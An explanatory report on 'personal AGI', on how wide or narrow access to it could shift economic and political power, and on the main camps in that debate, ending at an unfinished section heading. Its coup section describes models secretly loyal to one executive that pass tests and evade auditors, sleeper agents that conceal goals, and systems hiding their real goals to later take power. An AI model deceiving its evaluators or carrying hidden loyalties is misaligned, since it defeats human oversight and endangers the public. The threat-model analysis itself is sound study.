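# Personal AGI: when it might reach everyone, and how the spread of access changes who holds power and what can go wrong

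## What personal AGI and wide access mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. If AGI arrives, a few developers and governments could keep it to themselves, companies could rent it to the public as they now rent out chatbots, or almost anyone could own a copy and run it at home. A personal AGI is one that an individual can direct for their own purposes, whether they rent it or run it on their own machine. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, aims to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*).

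Both ends of this range are dangerous. If very few people have AGI, they may end up making the important decisions for everyone else with nobody able to check them, which researchers call power concentration. If nearly everyone has it, some of them will want to do harm.

### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical system that matches or beats humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0% to 100% using the cognitive tests that psychologists give people. In an earlier statement of its mission, OpenAI wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". Most well-educated adults cannot draft a patent or read a brain scan, so a system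 could in principle score 100% on the cognitive tests and still be unable to replace the specialists who do. A forecast or announcement of AGI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine its output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and runs the model there for customers. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Training and running models both take computing power, or compute, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres.

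Misuse is harm done by people who direct an AI to do it, such as a criminal who has an AI write malicious software or a government official who has one track political opponents. Misalignment requires no ill will and occurs when an AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues point out that whether an AI counts as aligned depends on whose intentions it is judged against. This matters for personal AGI because an AI that serves its user faithfully may still act against the wishes of its developer or of society at large.

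### Five meanings of "democratised AI"

People who favour wide access often speak of "democratising" AI, and the word is often vague. Of the research papers examined in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), 75% did not say what democratisation was for and 59% did not say what would bring it about. The stated goals were mostly more access and more use. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings that AI companies give the term: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. This report splits development into two abilities, holding a model's weights and building a model from scratch, which makes five meanings in all.

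Most people today **use AI systems through a service**. They need an internet connection, and Seger and colleagues observe that companies that promise AI for all still tend to charge for their more powerful products. The provider also decides what the system will refuse to do.

**Holding the weights.** Someone with a copy of the weights and adequate hardware can keep running the model whatever its developer later decides, and can also remove its protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decentralised power among the benefits of open-weight models, but warns that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public, such as giving access only to approved researchers, but these restrictions can fail. In 2023 Meta limited the weights of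 its LLaMA language model to academics and others it approved case by case, and someone leaked them publicly within about a week.

One form of access is being able to build an AGI. Seger and colleagues describe how more than 1,000 volunteer developers, with French government funding, spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. But a frontier model takes far more compute than volunteers can usually gather. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. A United Nations scientific panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading systems, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *UN's first global AI science panel warns...*.

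**Sharing the profits.** Governments could tax AI companies and pay every citizen a basic income. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if these ever reached a substantial fraction of world economic output, such as 1%. Neither scheme gives anyone access to the technology, but some of its benefits can spread without wide access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, and a poisoner could use it to find toxins. A small licensed group could run it instead, and the medicines could go to anyone who needed them.

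**Having a say in governance** means that the public, or a body that represents it, influences who may use AI and for what. One method is to pick a representative sample of the population by lot and have its members question experts and then decide. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) counts Meta's Community Forums and Collective Constitutional AI, a public exercise by the AI developer Anthropic, as first steps. It proposes a scale of "democracy levels" to measure how much further an organisation has gone.

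Giving the public a say in governing AI can reduce access, because people may vote for restrictions, as democracies already restrict certain medicines. Seger and colleagues therefore rank governance above the other meanings, and suggest that people who only want AI to reach everyone should speak of "broad accessibility". The ranking works best within one democracy because, as they concede, existing democratic institutions have no authority outside democratic societies, whereas a downloaded model can be used anywhere.

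People can use an AI system and still have little control over it, as the end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows. Some users had grown fond of the model's conversational style. OpenAI withdrew it around the release of its successor, GPT-5, then brought it back after paying customers complained. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A petition to restore it had almost 21,000 signatures when TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) appeared.

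An ordinary subscriber who relied on GPT-4o daily had no copy of the weights, so she could not keep the model running. She could not build its equal either, though some users tried to make their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI's *Business terms* also forbid business customers from using the system's output to develop competing models. Her subscription gave her no share of the company's profits and no vote on whether to retire the model. She could complain, and complaints had worked once, but OpenAI decided how much weight they carried. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model did remain available to programmers through the company's application programming interface (API), which connects outside software to its models. That access is still on OpenAI's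 terms. None of this makes the decision to retire the model a bad one, and given the 0.1% figure, a vote of all users might well have gone the same way.

### Power to act and power over others

Whether wide access would spread power depends on what one means by power. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical study of how people use AI to exercise power, distinguishes "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is the ability to get things done. "Power over" is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do. Suppose she wants the secrets of the firm he works for. She can threaten to have his arm broken, hack his computer so that his emails reach her, or change what he believes and wants by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society.

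Wide access to AGI would almost certainly spread power more widely. Lazar thinks language models could help people who cannot afford professional expertise, and an AGI would extend that help to nearly every kind of desk work. He also cautions that the gains go to those who have access, who are generally already well off. A pledge to reach everyone addresses that worry if it is kept and the price is low enough.

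Power over other people does not spread so easily. A company that rents out an AGI keeps some power over everyone who uses it. Lazar points out that when a model refuses a request under its developer's terms of service, the developer is using the model to govern users, who often cannot appeal. He measures such power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of that person's life it reaches and how many people are subject to it. A provider whose AGI handled many customers' work, health questions and news would have power that reached many people and much of their lives, even if it influenced each of them only slightly. In an evenly divided electorate, shifting every voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent could decide the result.

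Equal access also leaves other inequalities in place. If a tenant and a landlord in a dispute each have an AGI for a lawyer, both can argue far better than before, but the landlord still owns the flat and can perhaps pay for a thousand copies of the AGI to work on the case, while the tenant can pay for one. Stead and Hobbs describe the same problem at the scale of an economy, where a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market is structured.

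But the sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability of carrying out one's will "despite resistance", and a tenant with a competent lawyer can resist. Even if three companies supplied all the world's AGI, hundreds of millions of customers would give it different instructions, so the suppliers would have less control over what it does than their market share suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some philosophers treat power over others as one kind of ability, that of imposing one's will, while others think the two concepts are fundamentally different and that it is a mistake to combine them.

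In practice, whether an AGI counts as personal probably depends on what happens when the user's interests conflict with the provider's. A tenant who rents access to an AGI can use it in a dispute with her landlord, but it may be less useful in a dispute with the company that provides it, or with a government that can give that company orders. Letting users run the weights on their own machines would avoid this problem, but would also give the same freedom to people who want to do harm.

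### From the first AGI to wide access

AGI will arrive at different times for different people, but nobody can have it before it first exists somewhere. That first date is highly uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will have either levelled off near present capabilities or accelerated dramatically.

The next stage is the release delay, the time a developer has a model before the public can use it. The developer may spend this time on safety tests, or may prefer to use the model privately for a while. The frontier lag is then the time between a capability first appearing in a leading closed model and its appearing in a more widely available form, such as an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag of advanced open-weight models at only several months. If researchers measure that lag from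 the closed model's public release, the release delay must be added to get the total delay. The last obstacle to wide access is price, which includes the cost of hardware for anyone who wants to run the system at home.

Suppose a developer finishes an AGI in January 2030, tests it for six months, and starts selling it in July at about the cost of a skilled employee, which large firms can afford. An open-weight model of equal ability follows in April 2031, but it needs a rack of expensive chips, and a shopkeeper can't afford to run it until April 2033. The shopkeeper gets AGI more than three years after the developer and nearly three years after large firms. Access could also fail to spread this far if a developer never releases its AGI, or if the companies that publish open weights stop.

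The effect of these intervals on power and risk depends on how people use them. A six-month head start matters little if AI improves slowly, but it could matter a great deal if AGI takes over the work of improving AI, because whoever holds it would pull further ahead during those months. The same six months might also let software companies repair weaknesses before attackers have an AGI to find them with. Restrictions on compute make it harder for criminals to build or modify a powerful model, but they also keep the number of legitimate builders small.

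People who have thought about how access to AGI affects power and risk fall roughly into four camps. Those who fear power concentration expect AGI to leave control with the few who have it first and own the compute, unless others act to prevent it. Advocates of personal AGI want everyone to have one because they believe a society is safer and freer when many people hold power. Advocates of restriction would keep the strongest systems with a few closely guarded holders, because they think each additional holder raises the chance of misuse or of a misaligned system that nobody can recall. Supporters of staged access and shared control would give each new capability first to vetted users, often defenders, and later to the public. In the meantime, they want outside checks on whoever holds the most advanced systems.

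## The argument that AGI would concentrate power in a few hands

Rulers and owners have always needed the work and cooperation of many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the state and a workforce to produce its wealth, according to Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Large projects have the same need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. People who do necessary work can refuse to do it. Workers strike, officials delay orders they think illegal, and soldiers decline to fire on crowds. Usually they don't have to refuse, because the people above them know they could.

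AGI would remove much of this need. By definition it could do nearly all non-physical work, though robots would have to do the rest. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots still need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every task.

The argument also requires that a few people control most of the AGI. If they do, and they don't need anyone else's labour, they no longer have to bargain with everyone else over pay, laws or who governs. They might still choose to share, and whether they would use such power well is a separate dispute. But everyone else would depend on their goodwill, or on laws that somebody has to enforce.

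People would keep some leverage until almost none of them were needed. If machines do 95% of the work at a port, the remaining workers can still shut it down, and each of them may have more bargaining power than before. So partial automation could leave a small group of engineers or officers with a lot of leverage for years, while most other people lost theirs.

### Income moves from workers to owners

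The labour share is the part of a country's income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. Any group's share of total income is therefore its share of all wages times the labour share, plus its share of all capital times the capital share.

A hypothetical group that earns 30% of all wages and owns 5% of all capital gets 17.5% of total income when labour receives half of it, with 15% coming from wages and 2.5% from capital. If labour's share falls to 10%, the group gets only 7.5%, with 3% from wages and 4.5% from capital. To keep getting 17.5%, it would have to own about 16% of all capital, more than three times what it has.

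The group's members would still have more money than before if the economy grew to more than 2.3 times its original size over the same period. But they would be less able to compete for scarce things, such as city land, the best lawyers or a politician's attention.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) give reasons to expect such a fall. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, when capital and labour complemented each other. Having plenty of hammers makes workers more valuable, but hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them. They think Piketty is probably right about a future in which capital can do the work without workers.

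The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to the amount of capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. As capital per worker grows, labour's share of income therefore rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. For example, if owners and workers each receive half of all income and capital per worker then doubles, labour's share rises to 67% when σ is 0.5 and falls to 41% when σ is 2.

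Most estimates put it well below 1, as *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economist's reply to the essay, points out. That is why returns on capital have tended to fall as capital accumulates. But those estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to run them, so while they are good evidence about the next few years of ordinary automation, they are weak evidence about an economy with AGI.

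American workers already receive a historically small share of the country's income. Their pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Another official measure, which covers businesses outside farming and counts some income of the self-employed, was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

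AI did not cause most of the fall in labour's share, because the bulk of it came long before anyone used a chatbot at work. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business measure was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent surprising gains in productivity predate AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced ones in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). The figures show that labour's share can fall by more than ten percentage points without AGI, without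 any political decision to lower it, and without an end to elections.

### When the state no longer needs its people

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated, since they then produce more and pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that automation could remove this reason. If AI companies provided most of the state's revenue, officials would have reason to look after the companies instead. The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that some political scientists see in countries rich in oil.

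The research on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. His explanations included that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand representation, and that it funds repression. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found that reliance on natural resources did not generally push them towards dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

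Norway's case is encouraging for democracies that build AGI, because it suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that depends little on most people's work. But Norway still needed Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors. No oil state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so their history doesn't show what would happen in a state that could.

This loss of influence might happen without anyone wanting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the systems that run society, even without a sudden advance in AI or hostile machines. For example, a firm replaces its accountants with AI because it is cheaper, and a ministry lets AI draft its regulations because rival ministries work faster that way. Each decision is reasonable, but together they leave people with little influence over how the economy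 or the state behaves. In this scenario, even the owners may not be in charge for long, since an owner who insisted on making decisions personally would lose business to one who left them to AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a weakness, because a slow process gives people time to notice and object, and some already have. According to Reuters, the American midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid building of AI infrastructure. The gradual version of the argument therefore needs a reason why such backlashes would fail, for example that each country fears falling behind if it slows down.

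### Seizing power with loyal AI

Forethought's report describes a faster route, using AI that can control robots and that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for taking over a state, including weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The report argues that a head of state, a senior officer or the leader of an AI company could use such systems to stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

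Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who plans one has to persuade many people, any of whom may refuse or report him. Military AI could remove that obstacle if its designers made it obey one person. Forethought describes how this might happen without a plot. During a crisis with a rival power, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders. The developer trains them to obey both him and the law, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order.

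To prevent this, a robot would have to judge for itself whether an order was legal and refuse illegal orders, even if a general said they were legal. Armies may not want machines with that much discretion. Today's military AI is built to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law, so removing the operators would remove that check.

**Hidden loyalties** would be harder to guard against. Suppose an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with AI that obeys the chief executive. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to the models it builds, and eventually the company sells one of them to the army. The army tests it carefully, but the model is good at passing tests. If the company's AI is much better than anyone else's, outside auditors may be unable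 to find the loyalty either.

Researchers have built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would currently be very difficult because it takes a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. The danger grows if AI does that work and shrinks if detection methods improve at least as fast, but nobody knows which will happen.

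The third mechanism in the report is **exclusive access**. Companies already use new models internally for months before the public gets them. As models become more dangerous, Forethought expects companies to restrict them further, even among their own staff. Chief executives and senior officials, however, can demand full access on grounds of productivity or national security. A few people could then have superhuman help with political strategy, or with hacking into the army's robots, while their opponents had much weaker systems. They would not need to defeat the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

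Someone could also use AI to weaken a democracy from inside without any robot soldiers. A president who replaced civil servants with AI that put his directives first would have fewer people around him who could resign, leak information or delay his orders. AI would also let very few officers carry out surveillance that now takes thousands.

This argument describes what could happen, and history offers only partial evidence for it. If needing soldiers forces rulers to share power, countries that conscript more people should tend to become more democratic. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1909, after a campaign with the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 and kept a voting system that favoured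 the rich until 1918, and the Soviet Union had a huge conscript army without becoming a democracy. Scholars still disagree about how much conscription contributed to democracy.

Britain and the United States later gave up conscription, and nobody lost the vote as a result. This suggests that people can keep rights after the need that helped to win them has gone. But the soldiers who replaced the conscripts could also refuse an illegal order, and a fully automated army would remove that check.

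### A decisive lead

A developer or country might also get so far ahead that it could overpower all its rivals combined. The argument assumes that automated AI research, in which AI does the work of improving AI, lets the leader improve faster than everyone else and reach superintelligence first. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of "human takeover" by whoever controls it.

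Such a leader could gain power just by growing. If a company with 1% of the world economy doubled in size every year while everything else grew by 3%, it would own more than half of the total within seven years. No company earns 1% today, according to 80,000 Hours, which also lists many complications that make outgrowing the world less likely. The probability of a decisive lead depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The other two routes do not require such a lead.

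### Turning one kind of power into another

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of social power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and trade, military power from organised force, and political power from running the state. People can convert one kind into another, but never completely. A billionaire can pay for an election campaign but can't have anyone arrested, and a general with a hundred thousand troops may struggle to persuade the public.

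These kinds of power stay separate partly because converting one into another always takes people. A rich man who wants an army has to recruit soldiers, who may object to how he uses them. A government that wants to control opinion has to find journalists and censors. If AI and robots can do those jobs, money buys force or propaganda more directly, and anyone who has one kind of power can more easily gain the others.

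80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex automates AI research, which gives it a commercial lead. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council, and Apex uses its lead to obtain three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, the council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, predict disaster, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger, which are consumer versions of the two companies' models, are told that it serves the national interest.

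By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but have no need to. They have turned their economic power into political power through the council, and into ideological power through their systems' advice. The story is deliberately simplified, and it requires every auditor, journalist and foreign government to miss the bias or fail to act on it. Nearly everyone in it has an AI assistant, but a personal AI does not help people keep its maker in check if they have no independent way to tell when its advice is slanted.

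### What experts on AI risk expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may change their answers in the next round. Three rounds took place in late 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own area, the experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

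Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, averaging 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order means little. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% if governments and companies took no new measures, and at 11% if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

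The 18% covers more than the chance that a few people will end up making everyone's decisions. The study combined concentrated power with "unfair distribution of benefits" in a single category, and it counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, alongside a million deaths or comparable damage to democratic norms. An expert who expected AI to make inequality much worse could therefore give a high figure without expecting a coup.

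Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel, made up of people who study AI risk and agreed to take part, may be more worried than other experts. Specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters have. Power centralisation was one of the risks on which the experts disagreed most, because there are no past cases to count. The study is good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is.

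### Objections and replies

#### New jobs

Machines have replaced workers for centuries, yet most people still have jobs. New technology usually made workers more productive at whatever machines couldn't do, and new occupations appeared that nobody had predicted. Barr said that AI, too, is increasing demand for labour in some sectors.

The reply is that AGI could also do most of the new jobs. If it can keep a shop's books for $2 an hour, the owner has little reason to pay a human bookkeeper much more than that, and the same limit would apply to any new occupation AGI can do. There would be exceptions. People may prefer a human nurse or priest, the law may require a human judge, and plumbers would keep their jobs until robots improve. Such jobs could give many people a good income, but not all of them would give workers leverage, since a government can survive a strike by musicians more easily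 than one by its soldiers.

Workers also did not always fare as well in the past as the objection implies. The economist Paul Krugman notes that David Ricardo, writing early in the Industrial Revolution, changed his mind and concluded that machinery could lower wages even as it raised total output. Economists still debate whether Ricardo was right about his own time, partly because the data are poor.

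#### Taxes and votes

If income moves to the owners of capital, voters can tax them. Suppose the group in the earlier example makes up 40% of the population. A tax of about 32% on all income from capital, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would raise the group's share from 7.5% back to 17.5%. Many countries already tax some kinds of income at higher rates, so the required rate is not the obstacle.

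Such a tax would be hard to keep in place. An election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result, and loyal AI might replace them. 80,000 Hours adds that very fast change could make a vote every four years too slow to matter, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the vote. A democracy that set up redistribution early, while it still needed its workers and officials, would be in a much better position than one that waited. The backlash in the midterms suggests that voters can still put pressure on the industry.

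Voters can also tax only what their own government can reach, and two countries hold most of the computing power for leading AI. If an AGI owned by an American company replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, most of the profits arise in the United States, and Filipino voters have no say in how those profits are taxed there.

#### Competition among developers

Barr thinks much depends on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, he said, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", like the internet, and small businesses would get skills that only large ones can afford today. No developer could then charge very much or refuse service to its critics, because customers would go elsewhere.

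This is a good reply to the fear that AI companies will own everything, but a weaker one to the fall in labour's share. When competition cuts the price of AGI, the savings may go to customers, but they may also go to chip makers, landowners or the firms that use AGI in place of staff. Workers still lose their wages, whichever of these owners gains. Lower prices make customers richer but don't give them anything that a government or an employer needs.

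Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, doubt that open models can spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need capital to profit from open ones. For example, a shopkeeper and a supermarket chain could download the same model for free, but the chain could gain more from it because it has warehouses for the model to manage.

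People might still have leverage over AI companies after their labour has lost its value, because these companies need information that people produce, such as journalism, scientific data and records of how users behave. One journalist has no bargaining power, because anyone can copy an article for almost nothing, but an organisation that represented most journalists could withhold their work to demand payment and set conditions. This leverage would last only as long as AI developers need new information from people, and an AGI that could do its own reporting and experiments would need less of it.

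Competition also spreads abilities useful for attacking a state. *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, a forum post about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that rivals and eventually open models will probably match it. A smaller group could then disable important networks at a critical moment. Forethought takes the more hopeful view that different groups could keep each other in check if everyone had the most powerful capabilities. Both could be right, since disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it and staying in power.

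#### Reasons for doubt from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but it also gives reasons why power might stay distributed by default. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone an overwhelming advantage. If automated AI research speeds up progress only a little, rivals could keep up. These are strong reasons to doubt that anyone would gain a decisive lead or carry out the more exotic kinds of coup. They matter less for the economic route to concentrated power, because an AI no better than a competent employee could still replace most employees.

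Another reason for doubt is that the people who hold power today have a lot to lose. In a democracy they include voters, courts, the press and rich people outside the AI industry, and nearly all of them would want to stop a small group from taking over. But they can act together only if they see what is happening in time, and a group that intended to seize power would try to hide it. Some defences could also move the danger elsewhere. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president.

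Fear of misalignment might also deter people from relying on AI. A general who suspects that his robots have goals of their own will hesitate to stage a coup with them, and cautious companies will replace fewer workers. If so, making AI obedient would remove one protection against its owners. Forethought notes that this protection works only when the misalignment is visible. If a system hides its real goals, someone may trust it enough to seize power with it, and then lose that power to the system.

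### With many rival developers

Suppose that ten companies in several countries sell AGI of about equal quality, so none has a decisive lead. Exclusive access would then be much less dangerous, because an official who got special help from one company would face opponents who could buy nearly the same help from another. Forethought thinks a serious risk of a coup would remain. The head of each company could still keep its newest systems private for a few months, but nine well-equipped rivals would be watching.

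Hidden loyalties would also be harder to exploit, because an army could buy from several suppliers and have them inspect each other's systems. A plotter would then have to corrupt more than one company or find a supplier that nobody checked. An army that bought everything from a single supplier would give up this protection.

Open loyalty to a ruler is different because it depends on what the buyer asks for. A president who wants obedient AI officials and soldiers needs only one company willing to supply them, and he is more likely to find one if he has ten to choose from. Rules about whom government AI must obey would therefore matter just as much in a competitive market as in a concentrated one.

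Competition among AGI suppliers does least to preserve workers' bargaining power. Workers lose that power when AGI can do their jobs more cheaply, and ten competing suppliers would probably make this happen sooner by cutting prices. Even if almost everyone had a capable AGI of their own, employers and governments could still do without most people's work.

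## The argument for giving everyone a personal AGI

Advocates of personal AGI agree that the technology could concentrate power, and they see wide access as the remedy. Wide access would not restore the leverage workers lose when machines can do their jobs, but someone with an AGI could argue a case in court, find a flaw in a bank's software or check a minister's figures. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes two possible futures, one in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Altman prefers the second and wants OpenAI to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can.

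### Who makes the case

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells subscriptions, so providing a personal AGI for everyone would also be a very large business. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki named this as one of the company's three main goals, alongside building an automated AI researcher and accelerating the economy. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's principles also defend OpenAI's huge purchases of compute, which he admits "look weird" for a company with relatively small revenue.

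Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar promise in July 2025 in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, contrasting it with a future in which AI does all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". He argued the case at length in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land noticed that the essay never mentions advertising, which earns Meta most of its money. An agent's information about someone's health, finances and hobbies would also be useful for deciding what to sell them. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. This would help Meta, which has struggled to keep up with its rivals, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

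Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, software companies that build products on AI models and could suffer if a few developers controlled the supply of those models. Vitalik Buterin created Ethereum, which Roberts (2023) called the world's second-most-valuable blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner). Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes cryptocurrency communities as natural early users of the defences he recommends, so his programme could bring Ethereum new business.

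These interests help explain where the advocates disagree, though they do not make the arguments wrong. The company that sells a service promises access to it, while those who depend on models made by others want something no supplier can take back.

### Holders who check one another

Zuckerberg argues in Meta's essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better lawyers. He expects the same in business and politics, where well-equipped people would restrain one another as well as companies and governments. He thinks the most dangerous course is for developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even with responsible motives, because no other system could then check them.

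The example depends on working courts, where a judge hears both sides under the same rules and officials enforce the ruling. If a government ignores its courts, better arguments will not help the people who sue it. Wide access would therefore help most where checks on power already work. A small newspaper or an opposition party could examine a whole national budget in a day, but this would check the government only if someone in power had to answer its questions.

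Zuckerberg's plan for dealing with criminals is also hard to reconcile with a balance of power. He wants police and armies to have more compute than ordinary people, and in some cases better models. That is a sensible way to counter terrorists, but it gives the state an advantage over its citizens. He acknowledges the tension and says the law should restrict people's access only when "truly required".

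### Defenders who find and fix weaknesses

Software has far more flaws than a few security teams can find. Zuckerberg argues that one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had those skills, people would find and repair flaws everywhere. He cites Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and relied on openly available ones to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future dislikes Zuckerberg but agrees with him here. He told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open models helps protect voting systems and the infrastructure that pays benefits.

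Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, applies the idea to research. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He argues that if AI could endanger humanity, more of the best researchers should be studying it. Many of them can use the most advanced systems only by joining one of a few secretive companies, a situation he calls a "permissioned frontier".

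Finding a software flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. An AGI might find a flaw in a hospital's software overnight, but the hospital could take months to install the fix, and attackers with the same AGI could find the flaw in the meantime. Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is a separate dispute.

Buterin does not assume that defenders will win. His programme, d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), would speed up technologies that protect people more than those that help to attack them, and favour ones that work without a central authority. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but neglect defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or a ruler who offers protection and then never leaves, so decentralising without strengthening defence could lead to the concentrated power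 it was meant to prevent.

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042 to show what he wants. Within a day of scientists identifying its genetic sequence, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. A personal AI on the user's own device recommends restaurants with clean air. The outbreak ends after two months because air filters have already slowed it and about 60% of people follow simple advice on masks and staying at home. AI plays a small part in this story, since most of the protection comes from filters, sensors and laboratories that somebody has to pay for in advance. Giving everyone AGI would not build them, though it could speed up the research.

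### What people gain directly

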